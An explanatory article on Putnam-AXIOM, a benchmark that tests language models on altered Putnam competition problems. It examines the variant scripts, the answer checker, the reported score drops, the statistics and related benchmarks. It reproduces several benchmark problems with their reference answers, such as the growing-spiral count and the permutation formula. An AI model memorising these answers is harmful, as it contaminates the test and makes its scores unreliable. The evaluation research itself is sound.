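# Putnam-AXIOM: a mathematics benchmark that tests language models on altered Putnam problems

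## What Putnam-AXIOM is and how its problem variants are built

Putnam-AXIOM is a mathematics benchmark for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, used to compare models. The questions come from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, a yearly contest for undergraduates in North America. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Stanford University, describes the benchmark's current form, which has 522 competition problems and scripts that produce altered versions of 100 of them. A model that solves the originals more often than the altered versions may be recalling answers from its training data, and the researchers built the benchmark to make that comparison possible.

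The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) holds the Putnam competition on the first Saturday in December. Several thousand students work on twelve problems for six hours, with A1 to A6 in the morning and B1 to B6 in the afternoon. The problems in each session get harder as the numbers rise. Graders read the whole argument and give up to 10 points for each problem. In a handout for the *LSU Problem Solving Seminar*, Mahlburg (2016) warned students that partial credit is scarce and that a submitted problem typically gets 0, 1, 2, 9 or 10 points.

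Kedlaya posts the new Putnam problems and worked solutions in his online *putnam archive* as early as the Monday night after the exam. The organiser, the MAA, also puts solutions online. Its *2023 Putnam Problems and Solutions* (2025) gives the answer to problem A1 directly under the question, followed by two ways of reaching it.

Developers train language models on text from large parts of the web, so many models have probably been trained on pages like these. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model can answer from memory, which makes its score poor evidence that it could solve an unfamiliar problem of the same kind. Searching the training data for matching strings can miss contamination, because a problem may appear as a paraphrase or in practice material written by another contaminated model.

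### The idea of a functional variant

In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing fixed questions with small programs. One of their examples asks for the probability that the two E's are not adjacent in a random arrangement of the letters of SIXTEEN. The answer is 5/7. For any word of n letters with exactly two E's, it is (n − 2)/n, so a program can generate a word of 6 to 16 letters, insert it into the question and compute the new answer. Each program has one function to draw the random inputs, one to write the question and one to compute the solution. Running all the programs once produces a complete new version of the test, called a snapshot.

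They converted 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, and found that accuracy was 58.35% to 80.31% lower than on the fixed questions. They expected better prompting to narrow the gaps.

Their scoring rule partly explains the size of those figures. A model got credit for a problem only if it solved the original and every snapshot, so its score under this rule could never be higher than its accuracy on the originals. Gulati and colleagues adopted the programs but not this rule. They compare accuracy on the originals with average accuracy over five snapshots, and either can be higher.

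### Two versions

The benchmark has two versions, both by the same seven authors. Gulati, Miranda and colleagues presented the smaller one in the first *Putnam-AXIOM* paper in 2024 at MATH-AI, a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. A longer text of the paper, submitted to the ICLR conference, gives the details of that version. The larger version appeared at the ICML conference in July 2025. In both versions, the Original set contains all of the benchmark's competition problems, and the Variation set contains those that have scripts.

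| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 236 problems | 522 problems |
| Variation set | 52 problems | 100 problems |
| of these, variable names only | 26 | 63 |
| of these, numbers and variable names | 26 | 37 |

The 236 problems in the 2024 version date from 1985 to 2023 and cover eleven fields, including geometry, number theory, probability and differential equations. The 39 competitions in that period had only 468 problems, so the later version's 522 must include some from before 1985.

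### Choosing problems and forcing a single answer

A program marks the responses and can only check a definite final answer, so Putnam-AXIOM uses problems that have one or could be adapted to have one. This excludes much of what the Putnam asks for. Problem A4 of 2023, for instance, asks only for a proof, with no final number or formula to check.

Many other problems have answers that are awkward to check, such as a condition, a list of cases, or an example with certain properties. For these, Putnam-AXIOM uses "modified boxing", which adds a short last step to the problem so that it ends in one checkable expression. The model has to place that expression inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a frame around an answer. Of the 522 problems, 221 were modified this way.

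The paper's example is a problem about permutations, or reorderings, of the numbers 1 to n. If m is a whole number that has no factor in common with n, then multiplying each number by m and taking the remainder on division by n, with n written in place of 0, gives a reordering of the same numbers. The problem is to find every n for which each reordering of this kind equals some reordering carried out twice.

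The case n = 4 fails because multiplying by 3 swaps 1 and 3 and leaves 2 and 4 where they are, and no reordering carried out twice gives a single swap. The case n = 6 works. The only multiplier to check, apart from 1, is 5, which swaps 1 with 5 and 2 with 4, and carrying out the cycle 1 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1 twice makes the same two swaps. In general, n works exactly when it is 1 or leaves remainder 2 on division by 4, which gives 1, 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on.

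A model could state that condition in many ways, and a simple program would fail to recognize some of them. In the modified problem, the model must instead give the sum of the first k qualifying numbers as a formula in k. The first number is 1, and the other k − 1 are 2, 6, 10, …, which add up to 2(k − 1)². The total is 1 + 2(k − 1)², or 2k² − 4k + 3. For k = 3, this gives 1 + 2 + 6 = 9.

The extra step is easy compared with the problem itself, but a contaminated model can't recall its result from published solutions, which end with the condition on n and don't give the formula in k. A model that has memorized the solution still has to do some algebra, and if it makes a mistake there, the whole problem is marked wrong.

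The added step does not always change the answer. In the modified version of problem B1 from 1985, the solver must find five distinct integers such that the polynomial with those roots has as few nonzero coefficients as possible, then add the number of nonzero coefficients to the sum of the roots. The minimum is 3, which the roots −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 achieve. Their sum is 0, so the final answer is also 3, and a model that finds the minimum but ignores the sum is still marked correct.

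Gulati and colleagues mislabel the permutation problem as "2016 A1" in both versions of the paper. It is B5 of 2023, as shown in Bhargava, Kedlaya and Ng (2023), *Solutions to the 84th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, and on the 2023 problem sheet on the University of Toronto website. The real A1 of 2016 concerns derivatives of polynomials and has the answer 8 (Kedlaya and Ng, 2016, *Solutions to the 77th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*). The error does not affect the mathematics, but Gulati and colleagues also use these labels as a guide to difficulty, and this one moves the problem from the second-hardest position in its sitting to the easiest.

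The benchmark's reference solution to this problem also follows the one by Bhargava and colleagues almost word for word. For problems like this one, a model trained on the public archive has been trained on the solution as well as the question.

### Changing the names and the numbers

The scripts make two kinds of change. A variable change replaces the letters in a problem, say x with w, without changing the answer. A constant change replaces numbers, which also changes the answer. The authors also reword the problem statements so that a model cannot recognise a problem by its opening phrase. They describe the resulting variants as equally difficult.

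Problem A1 of 2011 shows all of this. A growing spiral is a path on a grid that starts at (0, 0) and goes east, north, west, south, then east again and so on, with each leg longer than the one before. Contestants had to count the grid points (x, y), with both coordinates from 0 to 2011, where no growing spiral of two or more legs can end.

Write N for the upper limit, 2011 in the original. The points that no spiral can end on lie along the left and lower edges of the grid:

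- all points with x = 0, which are N + 1 in number;
- the points with y = 0 and those with y = 1, from x = 1 onwards, N in each row;
- the points with y = 2 from x = 2 onwards, N − 1 in number;
- the points with y = 3 from x = 3 onwards, N − 2 in number.

The total is (N + 1) + N + N + (N − 1) + (N − 2) = 5N − 2, which is 10053 for N = 2011.

The variant printed in Putnam-AXIOM names the coordinates w and v, labels the points of the path L₀, L₁ and so on instead of P₀, P₁, and changes the limit from 2011 to 4680. The question now opens with "Determine the number of points" instead of "How many". The correct answer becomes 5 × 4680 − 2 = 23398, so a model that recalls the original answer, 10053, is wrong. A model that remembers the argument can still get full marks by replacing 2011 with 4680, so the variant tests for remembered answers much more than for remembered methods.

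To produce such a variant, a script must not only replace the number in the problem but also compute the new answer and carry the new limit through the reference solution, where 2012 + 2011 + 2011 + 2010 + 2009 becomes 4681 + 4680 + 4680 + 4679 + 4678. Someone must first work out how the answer depends on the number, which takes one line for the spiral.

Changing a constant in a problem does not always change the answer. Problem A1 of 2023 comes down to finding the smallest n for which 1² + 2² + … + n² exceeds 2023. The sum is 1785 at n = 17 and 2109 at n = 18, so the answer is 18 for any threshold from 1785 to 2108. A script that replaced 2023 with 2024 would therefore leave the memorized answer correct. Problem A1 of 2016 asks about divisibility by 2016. Kedlaya and Ng note that for a general number N in place of 2016, the answer is the smallest j for which N divides j! (the product 1 ×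 2 × … × j). A program can compute that easily, but again many values of N share an answer.

According to the paper, some problems cannot be altered this way because they depend on particular constants, their solutions do not generalise, or they have no constants or no answer that can be boxed. Problem B2 of 2023 illustrates the first obstacle. It asks for the smallest possible number of 1s in the binary form of a positive multiple of 2023. The first solution by Bhargava and colleagues uses the factorisation 2023 = 7 × 17² and the fact that 17² = 2⁸ + 2⁵ + 1. Replacing 2023 with another number would require a new argument.

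Scripts for generating variants exist for 100 of the 522 problems (19%), although the lay summary of *Putnam-AXIOM* on the ICML website says that the program rewrites each problem. Only 37 of those 100 problems get new numbers. The other 63 keep their original answers, so a model that recognises one of them under its new letters can still give the answer from memory.

### From a model's output to a mark

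Each model receives an instruction and four worked examples before the problem. The instruction is to write a detailed solution, simplify the answer as far as possible, and finish with a fixed sentence that contains the answer in \boxed{}. A program then extracts the boxed answer and compares it with the reference answer.

The program first converts both answers to a standard form. It removes the box, expands typesetting abbreviations, deletes spaces and the separators in large numbers, and drops words such as "degrees" or "dollars". This is meant to make 0.5, 1/2 and the typeset version of that fraction count as the same answer.

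Next it passes both answers to SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, which tries to read them as mathematical expressions. If SymPy cannot read one of them, the model gets no credit. If it can read both, it subtracts one from the other and simplifies the result. The answers match if the difference is zero, even if they are written in different forms. For example, √2 · √8 counts as 4, and a model that writes 1 + 2(k − 1)² for the permutation problem should get the same mark as one that writes 2k² − 4k + 3.

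The comparison has a five-second limit, and a timeout or software error counts as a wrong answer. A correct answer can therefore be marked wrong if it uses unusual notation or includes an explanation inside the box, so the scores reflect both mathematical ability and, to some extent, skill at following the format.

This procedure checks only the boxed answer, not the solution above it, which a contest grader would also grade. PutnamBench, a separate benchmark based on the same competition, instead asks for formal proofs that a program can verify.

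### Code and data

Both versions are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. The earlier data, *Putnam AXIOM Dataset* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), is available to anyone who shares contact details and agrees to cite the work. Its files contain the 236 original problems, a subset of 53 originals for comparison, and 265 variants, five for each of the 53. The published abstract and the ICLR submission both give the size of the Variation set as 52, but an earlier abstract cited on the data page gives it as 53. The page does not explain the difference.

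*Putnam AXIOM Dataset (ICML 2025 Version)* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) lists 522 problems, the 100 originals behind the Variation set, and 500 variants, again five for each original. Every entry has the problem, a written solution, the year, the exam label and the mathematical topic. The written solutions are also used to calculate teacher-forced accuracy, a second measure that does not depend on the boxed answer. The evaluation code is on GitHub.

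The data has an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits free reuse, but the MAA holds the copyright in the problem statements. Gulati and colleagues argue that using them for academic research of this kind is fair use under United States law.

The 500 variants are a fixed list on a public website, so a model trained after their release may have seen them, just as it may have seen the originals. Putnam-AXIOM proposes that evaluators run the generating scripts to draw a new snapshot each time. By contrast, Srivastava and colleagues decided never to publish the programs behind their version of MATH, and planned to release three new snapshots every quarter.

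## How models scored on the original problems and on the variants

Gulati and colleagues ran each model once on the Original set. To compare originals with variants, they ran five trials per model. In each trial, the model answered one randomly chosen snapshot of the Variation set and the matching originals. They averaged the five scores separately for variants and originals, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each average.

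### Scores on the full set

OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, solved 219 of the 522 problems in the 2025 version, or 41.94%. No other model solved half as many. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 101 (19.35%), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 83 (15.96%), and the older GPT-4 solved 59 (11.30%).

The other 14 models were small open ones, which anyone can download and run. Twelve scored below 10%, while Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct scored 11.49% and NuminaMath-7B scored 10.34%. NuminaMath had won a prize in the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for programs that solve competition problems.

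Several of the open models came in two forms, a base model trained only to continue text and an "instruct" model trained further to follow requests. The further training did not always help. DeepSeek-Math-7B's score rose from 4.02% to 6.89%, and to 8.62% in a third form trained by reinforcement learning, but Gemma-2B's score fell from 2.87% to 0.95%.

A model's score on the 522 problems is also an estimate of how it would do on other problems of the same kind, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way for o1-preview and about 3 for GPT-4o and Claude. The lead of o1-preview is much larger than these margins. GPT-4o's lead over Claude is only 18 problems, and a different selection from the Putnam archive could plausibly have reversed it.

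### Scores on the paired problems

The table gives the paired results for some of the models. The 2024 scores are out of 52 and the 2025 scores are out of 100, and the drops are in percentage points. A dash means the version has no paired score for that model.

| Model | 2024 originals | 2024 variants | Drop | 2025 originals | 2025 variants | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 26 | 18 | 15.4 | 51 | 43 | 8 |
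| GPT-4o | 9 | 5 | 7.7 | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 10 | 7.7 | 28 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 5 | 3.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 5.4 | 4 | 2.7 | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | – | – | – | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | – | – | – | 19 | 7 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | – | 6 | 7 | −1 |

Most models did worse on the variants in both the 2024 and 2025 versions. In 2024, 14 of 18 models scored lower on the variants, one tied and three scored higher. In 2025, 18 of 21 scored lower, two tied (Mistral-7B and Qwen2-Math-7B, both base models) and one, Llama-3.1-8B, scored higher. The scores in the 2025 table add up to 328 originals and 234 variants solved across the 21 models, a drop of 29%, or an average of 4.5 points per model.

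Many of the drops are small. Six of the 18 models whose scores fell in 2025, including Claude, lost only one or two problems. Weak models also have few correct answers to lose, so a large relative drop can be a loss of only a few problems. Gemma-2B-Instruct's score fell by 100%, from two problems to zero.

In both the 2024 and 2025 versions of *Putnam-AXIOM*, o1-preview solved eight fewer variants than original problems. The 2025 set was almost twice as large, so the drop in percentage points was about half as big. Claude's drop nearly disappeared in the 2025 version. The 2024 version lists Claude among the models whose confidence intervals for the originals and variants did not overlap. The 2025 version has no such statement about Claude, and the difference between 27 and 28 would hardly support one.

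The original problems that have variants are also easier for these models than the rest of the benchmark. In the 2025 version, o1-preview solved 51% of the originals that have variants but 42% of all 522 originals. The figures were 30% and 19% for GPT-4o, and 28% and 16% for Claude. Scores on the variants should therefore be compared with scores on the matching originals. If o1-preview's variant score were compared with its score on all 522 problems, the model would appear to do one point better on the variants.

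### Where the published figures disagree

The benchmark's best-known number does not match the paper's table. In the abstract of *Putnam-AXIOM*, both in the conference proceedings and elsewhere, Gulati and colleagues write that o1-preview scores 41.9% on the Original set and 19.6 points lower on the "paired Variations", a relative decrease of 46.8%. The table shows a drop of 8 points, from 51 to 43, which is a relative decrease of 16%.

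The two figures in the abstract are consistent, since 19.6 divided by 41.9 is 0.468. The drop is therefore measured from the 41.9% score on all 522 problems, not the score on the 100 that have variants, and the implied variant score is 22.3%. The lay summary of *Putnam-AXIOM* for the ICML conference gives the same comparison, with the best model's score falling "from 42 % to 22 %". But o1-preview's variant score in the table is 43%. Using the wrong set of originals cannot explain the difference, because comparing 41.9% with 43% would show no drop.

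The copy of *Putnam-AXIOM* hosted by the US National Science Foundation has the same table and repeats the 19.6-point figure in its discussion as an example of how sharply accuracy declines. A later version of the paper omits the figure from the discussion but keeps it in the abstract. Neither version has a table that yields the figure, and the 2024 results show a drop of about 15 points instead. The source of the 19.6-point figure is unclear, and the 8-point drop is the better one to cite because the scores support it.

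In the results section, Gulati and colleagues report drops of 37.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 36% for GPT-4o, but they divide by the variant score (9/24 and 8/22). A relative drop normally uses the original score, which gives 27% for both models (9/33 and 8/30). The table prints averages as whole numbers, but rounding could not raise either figure above 30%.

Putnam-AXIOM reports a 17% drop for o1-preview, which falls between the results of the two methods (16% and 19%) and could be due to rounding. In 2024 it divided the drop by the original score and reported 44% for GPT-4o, so that figure isn't comparable with the later 36%. If both drops are divided by the original score, GPT-4o's went from 44% to 27%.

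DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama lost 63% of its original score, falling 12 points from 19 to 7, which is a steeper drop than the 37.5% the paper calls the steepest. A smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen lost 11 points, from 23 to 12, or about 48%.

The number of models also varies within the paper. The abstract refers to o1-preview and "the remaining eighteen models", or 19 in all, while the lay summary gives 20. Both state that every model scored lower on the variants, but the table has 21 models, three of which did not. The abstract reports non-overlapping confidence intervals for ten of the eighteen, while the captions call the drop significant for "nearly all models".

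Some scores seem not to have changed when the benchmark grew from 236 to 522 problems. Both versions give o1-preview 41.94%, for 99 of 236 problems (41.949%) and 219 of 522 (41.954%), which are almost equal. Both also give Claude 15.96%, but 38 of 236 is 16.10% and 83 of 522 is 15.90%. The 2025 introduction gives Qwen2-Math-7B 5.51%, its score on the 236 problems, although the new table has 9.57%.

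The 2024 table of paired scores mistakenly uses two different denominators. The 50.0% for o1-preview on the originals is 26 out of 52, but the 33.96% on the variants is 18 out of 53. Out of 52, the variant score would be 34.6%. The same table gives fractional averages for most of the open models, such as 5.6 problems for NuminaMath, as expected for averages of five trials. All eight scores for the closed models (o1-preview, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude) are whole numbers, which would be very unlikely if they were also averages of five trials.

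Not all of these errors make the drop look larger, and correcting them does not change the general pattern. But because of them, the abstract overstates the result for the best model by more than a factor of two.

### How certain the drops are

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions. The interval reflects only the sources of variation that change between repetitions. Putnam-AXIOM's five trials used different snapshots of the same 100 underlying problems, and the model's responses may also have varied randomly.

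If a model solved the same 51 originals in every trial and the same 43 variants in every snapshot, both intervals would have zero width and the difference would look certain. But on another 100 Putnam problems, the model might have solved 46 originals and 45 variants. Intervals across snapshots are suitable for judging whether a model does worse on variants of these 100 problems, but they are too narrow for a claim about how much models rely on memory in Putnam mathematics generally.

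An interval that allows for the choice of problems is much wider. If the originals and variants were two unrelated samples of 100, the standard error of the difference between 51% and 43% would be

√(0.51 × 0.49/100 + 0.43 × 0.57/100) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 points. The 95% interval is roughly twice that on either side of the estimate, so it would run from a rise of 6 points to a drop of 22.

That calculation is too pessimistic, because the samples are related. Each variant has its own original, and a hard original usually has a hard variant. The relevant quantity is how many problems flip. If a model solves b originals whose variants it fails, and fails c originals whose variants it solves, then the drop over n problems is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

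√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The published totals don't show whether o1-preview's 8-point drop could be due to chance, because that depends on how many problems it solved only in the original form and how many only as variants. If it lost 14 problems and gained 6, the standard error is 4.4 points and the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 17, so the drop could be chance. If it lost 8 and gained none, the standard error is 2.7 points and the interval runs from about 3 to 13, so the drop probably isn't chance. Telling these cases apart would require a list of which problems each model solved in each trial.

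For two models in the 2025 table, the totals alone are enough to show that the drop is significant. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama solved 19 originals and 7 variants, so it solved at most 19 problems only in their original form and at most 7 only as variants. In that worst case, the standard error is 5.0 points, against a drop of 12. Gemma-7B-Instruct fell from 11 to 2, a drop of 9 points with a standard error of at most 3.5. Averaging over five trials can only make these errors smaller. With 21 models tested, however, one or two borderline results could occur by chance. The test is deliberately strict, and several other drops might well prove significant with the full data.

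In an appendix, Gulati and colleagues write that they left out questions with only two possible answers from most evaluations, including the chart that shows the intervals. The intervals may therefore be based on fewer than 100 problems.

The number of models whose scores fell is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent, because they all faced variants of the same 100 problems. If the scripts happened to produce awkward numbers in a few variants, or a wrong reference answer, every model would tend to lose those problems together, which could push most of the 21 scores down. If the models were independent and each were equally likely to rise or fall, 18 or more falls among the 19 that changed would happen about once in 26,000 tries.

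Many of the models are also closely related. Four are versions of Gemma, three are versions of DeepSeek-Math, and another three were trained on the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The 18 falls in score therefore count as well under 18 independent results. They make it unlikely that the drop is peculiar to one model, but they are weaker evidence that it would reappear on a new set of problems.

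### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

Researchers have argued over the same statistical point with variants of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, compares models' accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions with their accuracy on 50 sets of variants. For each model they used a one-sample t-test, which treats the score on the original questions as a fixed value and checks whether the average of the 50 variant scores differs from it. The difference was significant for every model except Llama3-8B and GPT-4o.

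The test is weak because it treats the original score as fixed. If the questions are treated as a sample from a larger population, a score of 80 out of 100 has a standard error of 4 points. The average of 50 variant sets can be far more precise, so a difference of a point or two may count as statistically significant even though the original score is uncertain by more than that. Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that the comparison involves two datasets and proposed a two-sample z-test, which accounts for the uncertainty in both scores.

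Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in an appendix to *GSM-Symbolic*, accepting that their results would not be significant under their critics' approach. They did not think extensive statistical testing would add much to the paper's main focus, but this reply is weak where the drop in scores is itself the evidence for a claim about reasoning.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) is a fuller re-examination that uses a generalised linear mixed model, a type of regression that can estimate the effect of altering a question while allowing some questions to be harder than others. When the models were analysed separately, 8 of the 20 showed a significant effect. The researchers then tested those eight with four other prompt formats. For five of the eight models, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, the effect was not significant with any of these formats.

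The drop on grade-school variants was real for some models but less widespread than first reported, and in several cases it depended on how the questions were presented. Gulati and colleagues used the same prompt format for every model. Nobody appears to have published a similar reanalysis of Putnam-AXIOM, which has as many original problems as the grade-school benchmark but far fewer snapshots.

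The size of a model's drop also depends on how the variants are chosen. *GSM-SEM* (2026), another test built on GSM8K, passed altered questions through filters of increasing strictness. With no filter, Grok 3's score fell by 1.09%, which was not significant (p = 0.17). With the strictest filter, it fell by 13.96% (p = 0.0035). GPT-4.1's drop grew from 2.81% to 12.19%, and the three Llama models in the comparison also had much larger drops under the strictest filter. The percentages from Putnam-AXIOM and from grade-school tests are therefore not on a common scale.

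### Newer models

There appear to be no published Putnam-AXIOM scores for models released after the 2025 paper. The newest models in its tables, which were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, came out in January 2025. The highest score still belongs to o1-preview, released in September 2024.

AI systems have since become much better at Putnam problems. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's program AxiomProver solved all twelve problems of the December 2025 competition, eight of them within the exam time. It wrote its solutions in Lean, a language for formal proofs in which a computer can check every step. An official proctor gave the company the problems as each session began, so they were new to the program. This is not a Putnam-AXIOM score, because AxiomProver wrote complete proofs for new problems and was not tested on variants, but it makes 41.94%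 a poor guide to what AI can now do on the Putnam.

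## Whether the drop shows memorization

Gulati and colleagues treat a lower score on the variants as a sign of memorization, meaning that a model recalls a problem or solution it has seen instead of working the problem out. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The models have probably seen the original problems and solutions in training.
2. They have not seen the variants.
3. An original and its variants are equally difficult.
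4. So a model that does worse on the variants owes part of its original score to memory.

*Putnam-AXIOM* states the conclusion with varying confidence. The abstract says the gaps "suggest memorization". The results section says statistically significant drops indicate scores inflated by contamination, and by the end the paper says many models "still rely on memorized artifacts rather than genuine mathematical reasoning".

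### What the models had seen

Most of the models have probably trained on some published Putnam solutions, but a model can train on a solution without being able to reproduce it. The strongest model, o1-preview, failed 49 of the 100 original problems that have variants.

Gulati and colleagues did not search any training data for the problems. They also had no comparison group of competition problems that the models could not have seen, because their collection stops at the 2023 exam and most of the models came out later. If memorization causes the drop, the drop should disappear on problems written after a model's training ended.

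Scripts had only just generated the variants, so their exact text was almost certainly new to the models. The models could still have known the mathematics, since a method remembered from the original problem also works on a variant.

### Whether the variants are equally difficult

The argument's most important assumption is that the variants are as hard as the originals, and this is also the assumption with the least evidence. Gulati and colleagues assert it in *Putnam-AXIOM* and its lay summary, but they report no test of it on people. They could have given half of a group of students the originals and half the variants, then compared the scores.

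New numbers can make the arithmetic harder even when the method stays the same. In problem A1 of 2023, for example, a solver can find the answer, 18, by adding squares one at a time until the sum exceeds 2023. If 20,230 replaced 2023, the answer would be 39, and a solver who didn't use the formula for the sum would have to do more than twice as many additions, with more chances for error.

Wrong reference answers would also lower variant scores. Two faulty scripts could lower a strong model's score by two points, which is more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop in the 2025 version but only a quarter of o1-preview's.

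Wording may also affect scores, even on problems the model has never seen. Mathematicians tend to use n for a whole number and x for a real one, and contest organisers edit their questions carefully. A script that swaps letters and rewords sentences can easily make a problem read less naturally. If models' answers only varied at random, they would gain about as many problems as they lost, but slightly awkward variants would lower all their scores.

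### Why results for each type of change would help

Because 63 of the 100 problems in the Variation set keep their answers and only 37 get new numbers, the possible explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | 63 problems with the same answer | 37 problems with new numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the problem and recalls its answer | Little or no drop | Drop |
| The model recalls the answer only if the wording matches | Drop | Drop |
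| The new numbers make the arithmetic harder | No drop | Drop |
| Some reference answers are wrong | No drop | Drop |
| The new letters or phrasing confuse the model | Drop | Drop |

Neither the 2025 version nor the 2024 version of *Putnam-AXIOM* gives separate results for variants with new numbers and variants with unchanged answers. The eight problems that o1-preview lost in 2025 could all be among the 37 with new numbers, which would be a 22-point drop on those and none on the rest, or they could be spread evenly across both types. It is even possible, though very unlikely, that o1-preview solved no variants with new numbers, because all 43 of its correct variants could be among the 63 with unchanged answers. Ruling that out requires results by type. The problems and variants are public, so other researchers could sort them and run the comparison.

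Separate scores would still not distinguish between some explanations, but the models' wrong answers could help. A model that answers 10053 to the growing-spiral variant has given the original problem's answer, which is strong evidence of recall. A model that answers 23397 has probably made a small mistake, since the correct answer is 23398. Gulati and colleagues discuss several kinds of error in the models' solutions but do not count how often a model gave the original answer to an altered problem.

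### The fine-tuning experiment

Gulati and colleagues also contaminated a model on purpose. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a way of training an existing model further with less compute. LoRA leaves each large table of the model's weights, W, unchanged and trains only two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model uses W + BA in place of W. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and an addition of rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

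The training task was next-token prediction, in which a model learns to continue a text one word or word fragment at a time, and it ran until the model stopped improving. The scores before and after were:

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 23% | 80% | 57 points |
| Variants | 12% | 33% | 21 points |
| Gap | 11 points | 47 points | |

The experiment shows that contamination can cause a large gap between originals and variants, but not that it caused the gaps in released models. Harder arithmetic or awkward wording could also cause a gap, and the model used in the experiment already had an 11-point gap beforehand.

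After training, the model solved 80 originals but only 33 variants. At most 37 of the solved originals can be problems that get new numbers, so at least 43 have variants with the same answer. On at least ten problems, therefore, the model solved the original but failed a variant with the same answer. New letters and wording can evidently be enough to stop a model from giving an answer it gives to the familiar text.

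The variants only partly resist contamination. The model's score on them nearly tripled, so judging it by that score alone would still have overestimated its ability. It may have recognised some problems despite the renamed variables, learned methods that carried over to new numbers, or become better at writing Putnam solutions in general. Training a second copy on different Putnam problems would have helped separate these effects, but the paper reports no such control.

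The paper describes the experiment in one paragraph, which leaves out the model's name, the training text, the number of passes through it and the LoRA settings. The paragraph refers to "models" but gives only one set of scores, without confidence intervals. The starting scores of 23% and 12% match those of the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen in the main results, so that may be the model used.

These omissions make it hard to judge other gaps against the 47-point gap. Training a model on a small set of problems until it stops improving exposes it to them far more than a few web pages in an enormous training collection would. Training models with one, ten and a hundred exposures to each problem would show how large a gap to expect from ordinary contamination.

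### PutnamGAP: renaming and new numbers measured separately

PutnamGAP, a later benchmark based on the same competition, does report the two kinds of change separately. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) introduced it in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*. It contains 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024 and five altered versions of each, for a total of 6,306 questions. Four of the versions rename the variables, and the fifth changes the numbers while keeping the steps of the solution.

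The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of two of the 18 models and the average change, in percentage points, across all 18, calculated from the published results.

| Change | Example of a new name | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.5 | 78.3 | – |
| Descriptive name | populationDensity | 52.8 | 75.2 | −0.8 |
| Unrelated words | walnutVioletTerrace | 47.6 | 74.3 | −2.7 |
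| Misleading term | primeFieldOrder | 49.5 | 72.8 | −2.9 |
| Random characters | xcQ7h2ZfRw9v | 46.8 | 72.9 | −3.2 |
| New numbers | – | 38.6 | 63.5 | −10.0 |

Changing the numbers in the problems lowered scores about three times as much as the worst kind of renaming did. The drop was significant at the 1% level for at least 16 of the 18 models.

Two of the four kinds of renaming, descriptive names and strings of random characters, both break the match with any text the model has seen. If models relied on remembering that text, both should lower scores about equally. Descriptive names barely lower them, so much of the drop from random characters probably comes from how hard they are to work with.

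If Putnam-AXIOM's variants behaved like these, with 63 losing 0.8 points on average and 37 losing 10, the overall drop would be about 4.2 points, close to the average drop of 4.5 points in the 2025 version of Putnam-AXIOM. The match is partly luck, since the models, problems and marking all differ, and Putnam-AXIOM also rewords its questions. Still, one would expect it if most of Putnam-AXIOM's drop came from the problems with new numbers.

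It remains unclear whether new numbers lower scores because models recall the old answers or because the new problems are harder. PutnamGAP does not settle this either. OpenAI's o3 wrote the altered problems and their solutions, and five runs of o3 had to accept each one twice in succession. These runs checked that the problem was solvable and the solution correct, but those checks do not show that the problem was as easy as the original.

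Hao and colleagues calculate that a flawed problem has less than a one in ten billion chance of passing. The calculation assumes that the five judges make independent mistakes, although all five are the same model. It also uses an error rate of 4%, from one wrong decision in 25 rejected problems. That rate measures how often the judges reject a good problem, but the calculation requires the rate at which they accept a flawed one.

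The human audit is better evidence. It checked a tenth of the problems with new numbers (about 105 problems) and found no substantive errors. This suggests a true error rate of at most about 3%, so faulty problems are unlikely to explain most of a drop of 13 or 15 points.

The reported results also contain some inconsistencies. Hao and colleagues write that renaming lowers scores by 3 to 5 points on average, which is more than most of the averages above. They put o3's loss from new numbers at 12.9 points in the abstract but 10.3 in the discussion. They also found that many models recovered some accuracy on renamed problems when told to change the names back to normal ones. This could mean that strange names interfere with reasoning, but restoring the names also restores text that a model may remember.

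Hao and colleagues criticise Putnam-AXIOM as too small to expose weaknesses of this kind. They cite its 2024 size of 236 originals and 52 variations, although they give the 2025 figures of 522 and 100 elsewhere in the paper. The criticism still applies to the larger version. With 100 pairs, an 8-point drop may be due to chance, while with 1,051 pairs some drops of less than 4 points are statistically significant. Gulati and colleagues also list the limited number of variants as a weakness and plan to extend them to all 522 problems.

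### MATH-Perturb: a comparison with problems less likely to be in training

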